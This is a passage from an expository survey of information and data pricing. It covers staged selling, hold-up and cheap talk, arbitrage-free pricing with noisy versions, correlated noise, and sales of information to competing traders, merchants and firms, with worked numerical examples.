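| 95% | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Under his own prior, the manager expects to gain 0.1 from better decisions and pay 0.1 for them, however many stages there are, so he expects no benefit from the ban. If A occurs less often than he thinks, the information is worth more than he expected. He then comes out ahead even without the ban, but the ban saves him money because staged selling lets the seller take part of that extra value. If A occurs more often than he thinks, the ban hurts him. Under staged selling, the free test would usually prove A and spare him the payment, whereas a single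 sale costs him 0.1 every time.

So a ban is justified only if the regulator knows in which direction the buyer is wrong. This assumption is easier to defend when the same decision comes up repeatedly. Zheng and Chen describe the seller's probability as the frequency of a state over many days, and a regulator could then use records to check whose estimate is closer. For a one-time decision, the regulator has no such record and can only offer another opinion.

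A regulator who does have the records could also publish them, but by this standard of welfare, doing so can leave the manager worse off. Suppose A really occurs half the time and the manager learns this. He now values full information at 1/2, the seller charges him 1/2, and his net gain falls to zero. His mistaken confidence had kept the price down. Measured by the true frequency, he is best off if he stays wrong and can buy only once, but few people would want consumer protection to aim for that outcome.

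Suppose the seller is right that one state occurs 90% of the time, and the undecided buyer would have acted on that state anyway. Full information is then actually worth 0.1 to him, but he pays 0.5 for it in a single sale. Staging raises his average payment to 0.569. Banning staging would save him the extra 0.069, but he would still overpay by 0.4.

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez apply their argument to online experts whose viewers watch advertisements instead of paying money. Showing all the advertisements first is like selling the information all at once, while spreading them through a video is like selling it in stages, often with a free opening. To protect viewers, a regulator could require all the advertisements to come first. Viewers cannot watch a negative amount of advertising, so the expert and the viewers cannot turn the sale into a bet.

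A ban could also remove a way to check quality. The firewall model leaves this out because both sides know exactly how accurate each test is. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026), a buyer wants to estimate a number from noisy data but cannot see which sellers have less noisy data. Each seller decides how many free observations to provide before she knows how good her data will be for that buyer. The buyer may use them only to judge how widely the data scatter, and then buys from the seller who offers the best combination of apparent quality and cost.

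Sellers don't always want to provide samples, because a sample of poor data can lose the sale and a sample of good data lets the buyer reach the accuracy he wants with fewer purchased observations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that, for any number of sellers, there are levels of data quality and buyer beliefs at which it is an equilibrium for no seller to offer a sample. But if those levels and beliefs stay fixed and enough competitors enter, the only equilibrium is for every seller to give the maximum sample, because a seller who gives less is too likely to look worse than a rival. In such a market, a ban on free samples meant to stop a monopolist from exploiting overconfidence would keep buyers from comparing data before they buy.

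### When neither side can make a binding promise

The staged seller in the firewall example cannot commit to future offers, but she honours the current one by charging the price she posted and reporting the result truthfully. Without any binding promises, Arrow's paradox returns, and each side has to worry about moving first.

Hörner and Skrzypacz study this *hold-up problem* with an agent who may be competent and can prove it to a firm that is thinking of hiring her. The firm has no reason to pay once she has proved her competence, but if it pays first, it pays for a test that it fears she will fail. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez note that this agent knows the state from the start, unlike the seller in their own model.

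Suppose the firm gains 1 from hiring a competent agent, loses 1 from hiring an incompetent one, and believes the agent it is considering is competent with probability 1/4. It would not hire her without more information, so a conclusive test is worth 1/4 to it. The agent knows that she is competent and that the test will earn the firm 1, but she can sell it for only 1/4.

She can do better by starting with a free, easy test that every competent agent passes and one in three incompetent agents passes by luck. Of 100 agents, 25 competent and 25 incompetent ones pass. If she passes, the firm's belief that she is competent rises to 1/2. The firm still expects to gain nothing by hiring her, so it would not have paid for the easy test, but the conclusive test is now worth 1/2 to it.

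She can then divide that test into smaller ones. When the firm's belief q is at least 1/2, a test that will raise it to q′ if she passes is worth 1 − q/q′. Two paid tests, the first raising the belief from 0.5 to 0.71 and the second raising it to 1, are worth 0.293 each, or 0.586 together. Ten smaller tests would bring her 0.67, and the total approaches 0.693 as the number of tests grows. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe this pattern, in which the agent may give away part of the information at the start and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

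Before any test, the firm expects to pay 1/4 in total under each of these schedules, because incompetent agents fail along the way and collect less. Dividing the tests moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones. This fits Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's observation that the seller in this model, before she knows her type, is indifferent between selling gradually and selling everything at once, and that in some equilibria she sells everything in the first period. Once she knows she is competent, she is much like the firewall seller. She expects the tests to go better than the buyer expects, and profits from the difference at each step.

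This exchange works without a contract. The firm pays before each test because it expects no test otherwise and the price is no more than the test is worth to it. Testing costs the agent nothing, so once she has the money she has no reason to refuse, and refusing would end the later payments. If she did keep a payment without running the test, the firm would lose 0.067 with ten tests, compared with 0.5 with one.

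However many small tests there are, the competent agent gets less than the full 1. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that a third party can make up the difference. In this example, someone trustworthy could hold 1 from the firm, examine the agent, and hand over the money only if she proved competent. The firm would pay 1 a quarter of the time, so still 1/4 on average, and all of it would go to competent agents.

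A seller can also use a threat to deter a buyer from taking information without paying. *Reselling Information* (2020) describes James Anton and Dennis Yao's 1994 solution, in which the seller commits to selling the idea to the buyer's competitors if he uses it without paying. She can then disclose everything at once, but only if he has competitors she can sell to and she can make the threat binding.

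### If the seller can only talk

The agent's tests work because an incompetent agent cannot pass all of them. If she could offer only *cheap talk*, meaning statements that are free to make and impossible to verify, competent and incompetent agents alike would claim to be competent. The firm would learn nothing from the claim and pay nothing for it. Dividing the claim into several smaller ones would not help. Sadakane (2017), in *Multistage Information Transmission with Voluntary Monetary Transfer*, notes that cheap talk is useless in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model.

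It can still command a price if the seller's own preferences depend on the state. Sadakane considers an adviser who knows how large a project should be but always wants it somewhat larger than the client does. Her temptation is to exaggerate. The client could counter it by paying more for advice to build something small, but after a single message he would have no reason to pay at all. A conversation in stages gives him one:

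1. The adviser says whether the right size is in the highest range. If it is, the client pays nothing and the conversation ends.
2. Otherwise he makes a voluntary payment, and she says whether the size is in the next range down.
3. They continue in this way for a fixed number of rounds. If he ever fails to pay, she says nothing useful from then on.

The client pays to keep the adviser talking, and the payments compensate her for reports that lead to a smaller project than she would like. Under some conditions he learns more than he could without paying, and both can be better off. Sadakane also finds cases in which the client does better than he would with the best possible neutral mediator. But the adviser does not reveal the exact state in any equilibrium. Possible applications include police informants, whose handlers often promise money orally and do not always pay.

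The prospect of future payments can also make the talk less informative. *News credibility and the quest for clicks* (Kawamura and Le Quement, 2023) models a news outlet whose audience bears a cost each time it consults a report. The outlet earns more if people come back, so it has an incentive to leave them uncertain.

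## When a buyer can combine several noisy versions

The menus so far are designed for a buyer who takes only one item. If he can take several, he may be able to combine noisy versions into a more accurate one for less than its listed price. In *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, a seller offers a forecast of next month's sales with normally distributed noise added. The version with noise variance 1 costs 500, and the version with variance 2 costs 200. A buyer can buy two copies of the cheaper version, each with its own independent noise, and average them. The noise in the average has variance (2 + 2)/4 = 1, so he pays 400 for a forecast as accurate as the one that costs 500.

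A buyer who gets around a high price by combining cheaper items is engaging in *arbitrage*. The seller cannot prevent this by limiting each customer to one purchase, because the buyer can open a second account, as Lin and Kifer (2014) point out in *On Arbitrage-free Pricing for General Data Queries*.

### A pricing rule for normally distributed noise

Let the *precision* of a version be 1 divided by its noise variance, and let P(x) be the price of precision x. Suppose a buyer holds two independent forecasts with precisions x and y, and gives the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w. The noise in his weighted average has variance

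w²/x + (1 − w)²/y.

The variance of the weighted average is smallest when w = x/(x + y), where it equals 1/(x + y), so the precisions add up. The two forecasts contain nothing useful beyond this average, because the gap between them is pure noise and is independent of the average.

The prices must then satisfy two conditions:

- P(x) ≤ P(y) whenever x ≤ y. Otherwise nobody would buy the less precise version.
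- P(x + y) ≤ P(x) + P(y). Otherwise the buyer would purchase the parts and average them.

In *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018) prove that these conditions are also sufficient. Their seller adds noise to the coefficients of a trained model, but the same rule applies to a forecast. Doubling the variance can cut the price by at most half, so if a version with variance 2 costs 200, one with variance 1 can cost no more than 400.

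A price proportional to precision meets both conditions, but it makes the exact answer infinitely expensive. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2012) shows that the seller can cap such a price or use a curve that levels off. In the paper's example, a buyer wants the total of 1,000 voters' ratings of a candidate. The exact total costs $10,000, and a total with noise variance 5,000 costs $1. A total with variance 50 can cost at most $100, because the buyer could average 100 of the $1 answers. A curve based on the arctangent fits the first two prices and gives a price just under $100 for variance 50.

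The second condition can cost the seller money. Chen, Koutris and Kumar describe four equally large groups of buyers who need precisions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and would pay 100, 150, 280 and 350. If the seller could charge each buyer his full value, she would earn an average of 220 per buyer. But precision 3 can cost no more than 100 + 150 = 250, and precision 4 no more than 150 + 150 = 300, so she earns an average of 200. Finding the best prices is computationally hard in general. If the price per unit of precision may never rise with precision, a fast algorithm can find the best prices under that restriction, and *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* confirms that they earn at least half the maximum revenue. In this example, they earn an average of 193.75 per buyer.

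### Bundles that do not reproduce the dearer product

A bundle can undercut an expensive product without providing as much information. In the earlier example, half the lenders were optimists with p = 2/3 and half were sceptics with p = 1/6. The best menu sold full information for 1/3 and, for 1/9, the experiment (2/3, 1), which gives a good report to two-thirds of repayers and to no defaulters. No number of copies of this experiment reproduces full information, because a repayer may get a bad report every time.

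Suppose the optimist nevertheless buys two copies with independent errors. Both miss the same repayer only one time in nine, so together they work like the experiment (8/9, 1). The pair is worth 7/27 (about 0.26) to him and costs 2/9 (about 0.22). Full information at 1/3 would leave him with no gain, so he buys the two copies. The seller's revenue falls from 2/9 to 1/6 per lender, which is no more than she would earn by selling only full information.

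*Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* proves that a rule against exact reproduction is too weak, using a dataset of three unrelated yes-or-no facts, X, Y and Z, each equally likely to be true or false. One buyer earns 1/2 for guessing X correctly, a second earns 1/2 for guessing Y, and a third earns 1 for guessing both. The seller offers X at 1/4, Y at 1/4 and the whole dataset at 3/4, hoping to collect each buyer's full value, for a total of 5/4. But the third buyer has no use for Z, so he buys X and Y separately for a total of 1/2 instead of paying 3/4 for the dataset. The rule allows these prices because X and Y alone do not reproduce the dataset.

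No change of prices or products fully solves this problem. Suppose the first two buyers pay a total of S. A buyer who earns 1/2 for a correct guess will pay t only if the information raises his accuracy from 1/2 to at least 1/2 + 2t. If the third buyer buys both their items, he can therefore guess both facts correctly with probability at least 2S, compared with 1/4 if he buys nothing. The two items are worth at least 2S − 1/4 to him and cost S, which leaves him a surplus of at least S − 1/4. His own item is worth at most 3/4, so the seller can charge him no more than 3/4 − (S − 1/4) = 1 − S. Her total revenue is at most 1.

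### Arbitrage-free menus

A menu is *arbitrage-free* if no buyer would rather have a bundle than the item meant for him. If that item is E at price t, the condition is

V(E) − t ≥ V(B) − t(B) for every finite bundle B,

where V is the value to this buyer and t(B) is the sum of the prices in the bundle. Bundles may include repeated copies. If B is empty, the condition is participation. If B contains one item, it is truth-telling. The conditions for an ordinary menu are therefore special cases.

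The seller can fix the lenders' menu by making the noisy version worse. If she offers the sceptic (1/2, 1) at 1/12, two or three copies are worth exactly their price to the optimist, and any other number is worth less than its price. She can still charge him 1/3 for full information, so she earns 5/24 per lender, or about 0.208, and keeps three-quarters of the menu's original advantage over a single price. No other version of the form (x, 1) earns more.

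This repair works only if the buyer chooses his whole bundle before he sees any message, as the definition assumes. An optimist who buys one report at a time can stop as soon as he gets a good one. He would then buy up to four reports and pay about 0.215 on average for information worth 0.292. The seller would earn about 0.149 per lender, less than the 1/6 from a single price. *Buy-many mechanisms are not much better than item pricing* (2019) leaves open whether buying in sequence matters for ordinary goods, but it does matter here.

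Two papers study the least costly way to acquire information in steps. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) shows that the resulting costs are exactly those that satisfy monotonicity and a form of subadditivity, conditions much like the two on P. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) calculates the cost of producing one experiment by repeatedly sampling another, and finds that producing several copies together can cost less than producing them separately.

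### Finding the best arbitrage-free menu

Because buyers can combine cheap items, the seller has to decide which ones to offer. Suppose some buyers want a single fact and would pay 1/3 for it, while others want a particular pair of facts and would pay 1. If both facts in a pair are on sale for 1/3 each, the seller can charge at most 2/3 for the pair. The seller therefore wants to offer as many single facts as possible without offering both facts from any pair a buyer wants. This is the maximum independent set problem, a standard hard problem about networks.

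*Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* uses this connection to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee revenue arbitrarily close to the maximum, even with finitely many states. When there are too many states to list and the seller has only a compact description of them, no such algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum revenue.

The problem is easier if there are few buyer types and actions. With payoffs between 0 and 1, *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* gives an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the best revenue. The algorithm removes every item priced below a small threshold δ. A bundle of more than 1/δ items then costs more than any information could be worth, so only finitely many bundles remain to check. The algorithm also groups states with similar payoffs, and cuts prices slightly at the end to remove any remaining incentive to combine items.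 With n types and m actions, its running time grows like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to nm. In one simulated market with eight types and four actions, it took about three minutes at ε = 0.1.

If a seller offers only full information at one price, buyers have nothing to combine, and the earlier limits on her losses still hold. She earns at least 1/k of the best arbitrage-free revenue, where k is the smaller of n and 1 + ln H, and H is again the ratio of the highest to the lowest positive value of full information. If H is 10 and there are at least four types, she earns at least about 30%. The 1/k guarantee cannot be improved, because in the worst cases each buyer wants a different, unrelated fact, and no bundle can undercut those sales.

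The loss was much smaller in the simulated markets in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, which had two to eight types. On average, the algorithm earned between 0.96 and 1.70 times as much as the best single price, depending on the market. This ratio can fall below 1 because the algorithm is approximate.

### Does every copy carry fresh noise?

The forecast buyer gained from a second copy only because its noise was independent of the noise in the first. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* defends the assumption of independent noise by pointing out that buyers can split their purchases across accounts. Li, Li and colleagues derive independence by assuming that the seller keeps no record of her customers or past answers.

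Under either argument, the seller can still draw the noise once, instead of afresh for each order, and give the same noisy forecast to everyone who orders that version. She doesn't need to know who they are, so a buyer gains nothing by opening more accounts. The average of two identical forecasts still has variance 2, so she can keep the prices of 500 and 200. Lin and Kifer similarly argue that, for answers without random noise, buying the same answer twice should cost no more than buying it once.

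Part of the algorithm in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* relies on a shared draw. When the states are discrete, the algorithm randomly divides them into substates, and every copy a buyer purchases depends on the same substate.

The seller must also correlate the noise across versions of different accuracy. *Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2011) gives an example in which Alice receives data with noise variance 1 and Bob receives the same data with independent noise of variance 4. If they pool their copies, the precisions add to 1.25 and the variance falls to 0.8. The data owner can avoid this by making Bob's copy by adding noise of variance 3 to Alice's. Alice then learns nothing new from Bob's copy. *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) also uses correlated noise, so that a group who share their copies learn no more than their best-informed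 member.

The credit bureau can do this too, by choosing once, at random, which repayers will not get a good report. Every copy of (2/3, 1) then contains the same errors, so the original menu earns 2/9 again, even if the optimist buys one report at a time. With two states and two actions, the best menu never needs more than full information and one noisy version, so reusing the noise removes the arbitrage problem completely. Noise that comes from gaps in the bureau's file works this way automatically, because a second report from the same file repeats the mistakes.

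Reusing noise does not help when buyers combine different facts, as in the example with X, Y and Z, where the items contain no noise. It can also fail when a buyer can ask for the same figure in different ways. Someone who wants the voters' total rating could buy the total, then buy the totals for two halves of the electorate and add them. Unless the seller links the noise in all three answers, the buyer gets a second estimate with new errors. The seller also cannot control the noise in a rival's product, so a buyer can still average forecasts from two sellers.

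A seller may also add independent noise to each customer's information, as in Admati and Pfleiderer's model, because traders with identical information would reveal it through the asset's price. But if the customers can pool what they buy, they can average away the errors.

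## When the information sold affects a competitor

Traders who buy differently noisy versions of the same information can reduce its value to each other, even if they never pool their versions. If the information is good news, its buyers place orders that push up the asset's price, and people who paid nothing can infer from the rise that someone has learned something good. The value of the information to one trader therefore depends on how many others have bought it and how accurate their versions are.

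### Why each trader gets different noise

Admati and Pfleiderer built their 1986 theory on this problem. Suppose, for example, that the asset's value has variance 1 and the seller knows it exactly. She sells each of many traders the value plus an independent error with precision x (1 divided by the error's variance). All the traders dislike risk equally. Other people place random orders, also with variance 1, for reasons such as needing cash.

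1. A trader with a more precise copy trades more on it. In suitable units, his order rises by x when his copy rises by 1.
2. The independent errors cancel out across many traders, so total orders equal x times the true value plus the random orders.
3. Anyone who sees the price can therefore estimate the value with an error of variance 1/x², which is a precision of x².
4. A trader who sees only the price knows the value with precision 1 + x². If he also has a copy, the precision is 1 + x² + x.

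With the standard form of risk aversion for such models, the copy is worth half the logarithm of the ratio between these two precisions:

½ ln[(1 + x + x²)/(1 + x²)].

| Precision of each copy (x) | Precision of the price (x²) | Worth if only one trader has a copy | Worth if every trader has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.42 | 0.03 |

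A single trader would pay more for every improvement in accuracy. But a seller who serves everyone does best with x = 1. A copy four times as precise is worth about half as much, because the market price then reveals almost everything in it. If she sold the exact value, the market price would reveal it completely and nobody would pay for it.

The seller could instead add noise once and give every buyer the same copy, but each copy would then be worth at most 0.14, compared with 0.20 when the errors are independent. With identical copies, the price contains the same errors plus noise from the random orders, so it adds nothing to what a buyer already knows. With independent errors, a buyer learns more from the price and his copy together than from either alone.

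A seller can also keep the information to herself and trade on her customers' behalf. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares selling signals with selling shares in a portfolio that the seller manages using her own information. A trader who buys a signal ignores the fact that his orders make everyone else's signal less valuable. A seller who manages the portfolio herself can limit this loss by trading less. But if traders are identical and each portfolio share has the same price however many they buy, selling signals lets her capture more of the information's value to them. Which method is better for her depends on how much the asset's market price reveals.

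### Selling the right answer to one merchant

Merchants who compete for the same customer affect each other more directly than traders do through a price that they all see. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) considers a platform that knows which of two products a shopper prefers. Each of two merchants chooses one product to show the shopper. A merchant with profit margin v earns v if he shows the right product, and loses αv if his rival does. If α is 1/2, for example, a merchant who shows the right product is left with v if his rival is wrong and v/2 if both are right.

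The margin is the merchant's private type. It is independent of what the shopper wants, and both merchants start with the same belief about what the shopper wants. Whatever his rival does, a merchant does best by showing the product he thinks the shopper is more likely to want. So the rival's information changes his profit but not which product he shows.

The platform would like to sell the right answer to one merchant and have the other show the wrong product. It can't do this by always giving the second merchant the wrong answer, because he would then show the other product. Bonatti and colleagues prove that a merchant will follow recommendations only if they are right at least as often as his own best guess. This is the obedience condition again, but it applies only on average, so the platform can still choose *when* he is right.

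The most profitable rule uses virtual values, which subtract from a merchant's margin the rent that serving him would leave to others. The platform gives merchant i the right recommendation when

φ(vⱼ) ≤ max{φ(v\*), φ(vᵢ)/α},

where j is his rival, φ(v) = v − [1 − F(v)]/f(v) is the virtual value, and v\* is the margin at which F(v\*) equals the accuracy of a merchant's own guess. The first term in the braces makes sure that he is right often enough to obey. The second gives him the right answer when he is valuable enough to the platform compared with his rival. A planner who wanted to maximize the merchants' total profit would use the same rule with the margins themselves in place of the virtual values.

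Suppose α is 1/2, the shopper is equally likely to want either product, and margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then φ(v) is 2v − 1 and v\* is 1/2. The table shows the rule's outcome for four pairs of merchants.

| Margins of the two merchants | Who gets the right recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | both |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | only the merchant at 0.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | only the merchant at 0.8 |
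| 0.8 and 0.9 | both |

The merchant whose margin is 0.4 gets the right recommendation when his rival's margin is below 1/2 and the wrong one otherwise. He doesn't know his rival's margin, so he expects the recommendation to be right half the time and may as well follow it. The platform has to let him be right that often, so it gives him the right recommendation when his rival would not pay to keep him uninformed and the wrong one when his rival would.

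### Paying for what a rival is not told

Merchants with margins below 1/2 pay nothing in this example. A merchant just above 1/2 pays 1/8, although his recommendation is hardly better than a coin flip. If he refused to take part, the platform would give his rival the right recommendation every time. By paying, he cuts this to half the time, which saves him half of αv, or 1/8. As his margin rises towards 1, his own recommendation comes to be right every time and his payment rises to 0.53.

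The platform earns about 0.198 per merchant. If the merchants did not compete, it would sell the right answer for 1/4 to the half of them with margins above 1/2, and earn 0.125 per merchant. In their simulations, Bonatti and colleagues likewise find that revenue rises as competition intensifies, while the merchants' total profit falls.

Most merchants would be better off if the platform sold nothing. A merchant and its rival would then both guess, and the merchant would earn v/4 on average. When the platform sells information, merchants with margins below 1/2 earn nothing, because their rivals are always right while they are right only half the time. In this example, only merchants with margins above about 0.85 gain from the sale. The others take part because the platform has committed to helping their rivals if they don't.

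If α is above 1, the merchants face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each wants to be right but both would earn more if both were wrong. The platform can then raise its revenue by misleading both of them. For example, at α = 2, it gives the wrong recommendation to both merchants when their margins are 0.8 and 0.9. They still follow it because each is right often enough against other rivals. Both merchants therefore show the shopper the wrong product, but the model does not include shoppers.

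The merchants' prior knowledge limits these payments in two ways. A merchant who already has a good guess loses less by refusing to take part, and he will not follow a recommendation that is often wrong. If the shopper wants one of the products with probability 3/4, every merchant must get the right recommendation at least three-quarters of the time. In the example with α = 1/2, merchants with margins below 5/8 then pay nothing, and revenue falls from 0.198 to 0.118 per merchant.

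Bonatti and colleagues compare this with the sale of a physical good that hurts those who don't get it, such as a machine that lets one firm undercut another. A firm without the machine has no way to produce its own, so the seller can charge almost every firm, including those she doesn't supply. A merchant without information can still guess, so some merchants pay the seller nothing, however fierce the competition.

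With more than two merchants, Bonatti and colleagues divide the total loss α evenly among a merchant's rivals. Revenue per merchant then levels off as the number of merchants grows, because each one in effect competes with the average of the others.

### How many firms to serve at one price

A seller who can't tailor her product to each buyer may still limit how many buyers she serves. *Data and Inequality* (Groh, 2026) studies firms that compete for machines and workers instead of customers. A firm without data has to rent its machines before it knows how profitable it will be, but it can hire workers afterwards. Buying data lets it learn its profitability before it rents. The seller posts one price, and all firms are identical when they decide whether to buy.

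Let λ be the share of firms that buy and D(λ) the gap between the expected profits of a firm with data and a firm without. The seller earns λD(λ). Groh proves that D is always positive but falls as λ rises, because firms with data bid up the cost of whichever input they use more heavily. The seller has to decide whether serving the last few firms is worth lowering the price for everyone.

Whether the seller sells data to every firm depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is zero if firms must use the two in fixed proportions and grows as replacement becomes easier. Groh finds that the seller serves every firm if σ is between 1 and 1/(1 − θ), where θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when a firm's returns diminish more slowly as it expands. The seller leaves some firms without data if σ is close enough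 to zero or high enough.

A seller can earn more by leaving a few firms without data, as an extreme case shows. Suppose every machine needs almost exactly one worker, and there are as many workers as machines. Half of all firms will turn out to have nothing to sell, and the others earn the square root of the number of machines they run. If even a few firms lack data, some of them rent machines they will not use. There are then more workers than working machines, and the wage drops to almost nothing. Nearly all the income from the two inputs goes to machine rent, so knowing how many machines to rent is very valuable. The seller can charge about 0.177 when selling to 99% of firms. If everyone has data, no machine stands idle and wages recover. If wages then make up two-thirds of the income from the two inputs, renting an idle machine costs less, and the data are worth only 0.088.

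The seller in this case doubles her revenue by leaving out one firm in a hundred, and workers lose nearly all their wages as a result. Groh shows more generally that, compared with free data, a monopoly seller lowers wages if σ is low enough and raises them if it is high enough. Groh cites evidence that machines and workers complement each other in practice, but the effect may not be strong enough for a seller to restrict access, and the theorem gives no cut-off that applies to every industry.

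### When the seller competes with her buyer

So far the seller has had no stake in what her customers do with the information. But a platform that sells demand data to merchants may also run its own shop. Falconer and colleagues trace models of sellers who take part in the market they inform back to a 1988 paper by Admati and Pfleiderer. In their own model, the seller and one buyer both face the matching problem. Each earns 1 for being right and loses τ when the other is right. The seller knows the state, so she is always right. She receives a payment for her information but loses τ whenever it corrects a mistake by the buyer.

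In the 2026 version of the paper, the two firms start from a common prior and agree on how the buyer's private evidence relates to the state. If a message raises the buyer's accuracy by ε, he will pay at most ε for it, and selling it costs the seller τε. Her profit is at most (1 − τ)ε, so she should sell nothing if τ is 1 or more.

If buyers' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she should offer full information at a single price for any τ below 1. At price t, buyers with beliefs between t and 1 − t purchase it, and together they gain an average of 1/4 − t² per potential buyer. Her profit is therefore

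t(1 − 2t) − τ(1/4 − t²),

which is highest at t = 1/[2(2 − τ)], where it equals (1 − τ)²/[4(2 − τ)].

| τ | Price | Share who buy | Seller's profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1/4 | 0.29 | 43% | 0.080 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.042 |
| 3/4 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.013 |
| 1 | no sale | 0% | 0 |

Competition raises the price and shrinks the market, but everyone who buys still learns the state. Without payment, the seller would share nothing at any positive τ, because giving everyone full information would lower her payoff by τ/4. For τ below 1, both sides can gain if she charges for the information.

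The seller would prefer to mislead the buyer, but she cannot if they share a prior. He follows a message only if he expects it to make him right at least as often as before. Because their priors match, she expects the same once she takes his private evidence into account. The worst message he will follow leaves his accuracy unchanged, so it helps her no more than saying nothing.

### Whether competition calls for more noise

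Competition can make a seller more willing to offer a noisy version. The two lenders in the earlier example lean opposite ways, the optimist with a belief of 2/3 and the sceptic with a belief of 1/6. Without competition, the seller offered full information at a price of 1/3 and the experiment (2/3, 1) at 1/9, or sold everyone full information at 1/6 if optimists were rare.

If she also competes with the lenders, full information has a further disadvantage, because it corrects more of the sceptics' mistakes. The menu now beats the single price whenever the share of optimists is above

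(1 − τ)/(4 − τ).

This is 1/4 when τ is zero and 1/7 when τ is 1/2. The noisy version stays the same. Falconer and colleagues prove that for any two buyers who lean opposite ways, competition can change whether the seller offers the noisy version but doesn't have to change how noisy she makes it. If the two buyers lean the same way, she never needs a noisy version, and competition makes her more likely to sell nothing to the more confident one.

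When beliefs are spread smoothly over the whole range, strong competition instead makes it best to sell only full information at one price. Falconer and colleagues show that this holds once τ is close enough to 1, even if the best menu without competition includes a noisy version. At that point the seller can profit only from buyers who are almost undecided. Over such a narrow range of beliefs, any smooth distribution is nearly flat, much like the uniform one in the table.

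For any fixed distribution of beliefs, the seller's profit and the buyer's average accuracy fall or stay the same as τ rises. But average accuracy may fall because there are fewer sales rather than because messages are noisier.

### When the two firms disagree about the odds

An earlier version of the model, from 2025, gave the seller her own belief about the state. When she also knows the buyer's belief, the model is simple enough to work out directly. Suppose the buyer gives state A probability p, above one half, and the seller gives it probability s before she learns the state. Without information, the buyer acts as if the state is A.

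Full information will correct him if the state is B. He thinks this has probability 1 − p, so he will pay 1 − p. She thinks it has probability 1 − s, so she expects the sale to cost her τ(1 − s). Selling full information beats selling nothing when

τ < (1 − p)/(1 − s).

Suppose p is 2/3. If s is 4/5, the seller gains from the sale as long as τ is below 5/3. She thinks the buyer is probably right already, so she expects to correct few mistakes. If s is 1/5, the limit drops to 5/12, because she expects him to be wrong four times in five and would prefer that he stay wrong.

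A limit above 1 is possible only because the firms disagree. When τ is above 1, each corrected mistake costs the seller more than it earns the buyer, so the two firms together lose from the sale. They trade anyway because the seller thinks corrections will be rarer than the buyer does. If τ is 1.5, she charges 1/3 and expects corrections to cost her 0.3. If the buyer's belief of 2/3 is accurate, they will cost her 0.5 on average.

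Disagreement also weakens the protection that obedience gives the buyer. Suppose the seller gives him the experiment (1/2, 1) for free. It proves A in half of the cases where A is true and otherwise casts doubt on it. After a doubtful message, he considers A and B equally likely, so he is willing to switch to B. He expects to be right two times in three, the same as without the experiment. But by the seller's belief, the experiment lowers his accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6, which is worth 0.2τ to her. When τ is above 5/6, she prefers this to selling him full information at 1/3.

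The same thing happens for any p above one half. The noisiest experiment of this kind that the buyer will still follow is ((2p − 1)/p, 1), and the seller expects it to change his accuracy by

1 − s/p.

This is negative whenever she is more confident of A than he is. The firewall seller used the same kind of free test to raise her later price, but here the seller profits from the mistakes she expects the test to cause. As in that example, the buyer must keep his own belief even though he knows hers. If her offer made him suspect that A was more likely than he thought, he would ignore the doubtful message.

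The thresholds printed in the 2025 version differ from these and rest on a faulty cost formula. A buyer with full information is always right, so the seller should expect to lose exactly τ. The appendix instead multiplies the probability of each message by the seller's original belief about the state, as though the message and the state were unrelated. For full information this gives τ[s² + (1 − s)²], which is only τ/2 for an undecided seller. The 2026 version drops the separate beliefs and ties the seller's cost directly to the buyer's gain in accuracy.

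### Selling part of the data to a rival

Falconer and colleagues use a fixed loss τ for each correct decision and note that this leaves out competition in prices. When firms compete in prices, a better-informed rival may change what he charges everyone. *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* (2022) summarizes the usual finding that firms that know more about consumers compete harder for each one, so prices and profits fall. Firms therefore generally lose by sharing all their data.

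Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Selling Data to a Competitor*, study a firm that sells data about only some consumers, and look for sales that raise both firms' profits. Six shoppers are enough to show how this can happen. All of them value the rival's product at 10. They differ in how much they value the seller's product:

- One shopper is devoted to the rival and values the seller's product at 0.
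- Two lean towards the rival and value the seller's product at 6.
- Three are neutral and value it at 10.

Neither firm has any costs. The seller recognizes every shopper and can make each one a private offer after seeing the rival's public price. The rival can make private offers only to shoppers he has data about. If he has no data, his best public price is 4, which wins the devoted shopper and the two who lean his way. They would pay no more than 4, because the seller could offer them her product for free. The seller undercuts him slightly and sells to the three neutral shoppers for about 4 each.

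Suppose she sells him data that identify only the two shoppers who lean his way. He offers them a private price of 4 and raises his public price to 10 for the devoted shopper, which lets her charge the neutral shoppers almost 10. If she had sold him data about everyone, both firms would have made private offers to the neutral shoppers and driven the price down to zero.

| Data the rival has | Rival's profit | Seller's profit | Total paid by shoppers |
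|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| The two who lean his way | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| All six | 18 | 0 | 18 |

These profits exclude the payment for the data. The rival would pay up to 6 for either dataset, but the seller earns far more by selling the smaller one, and would even give it away. She withholds data so that the rival has no reason to compete for the shoppers she wants, unlike the earlier sellers, who withheld information to separate buyers with different valuations. Both firms gain at the shoppers' expense, and shoppers pay least when the rival knows everything.

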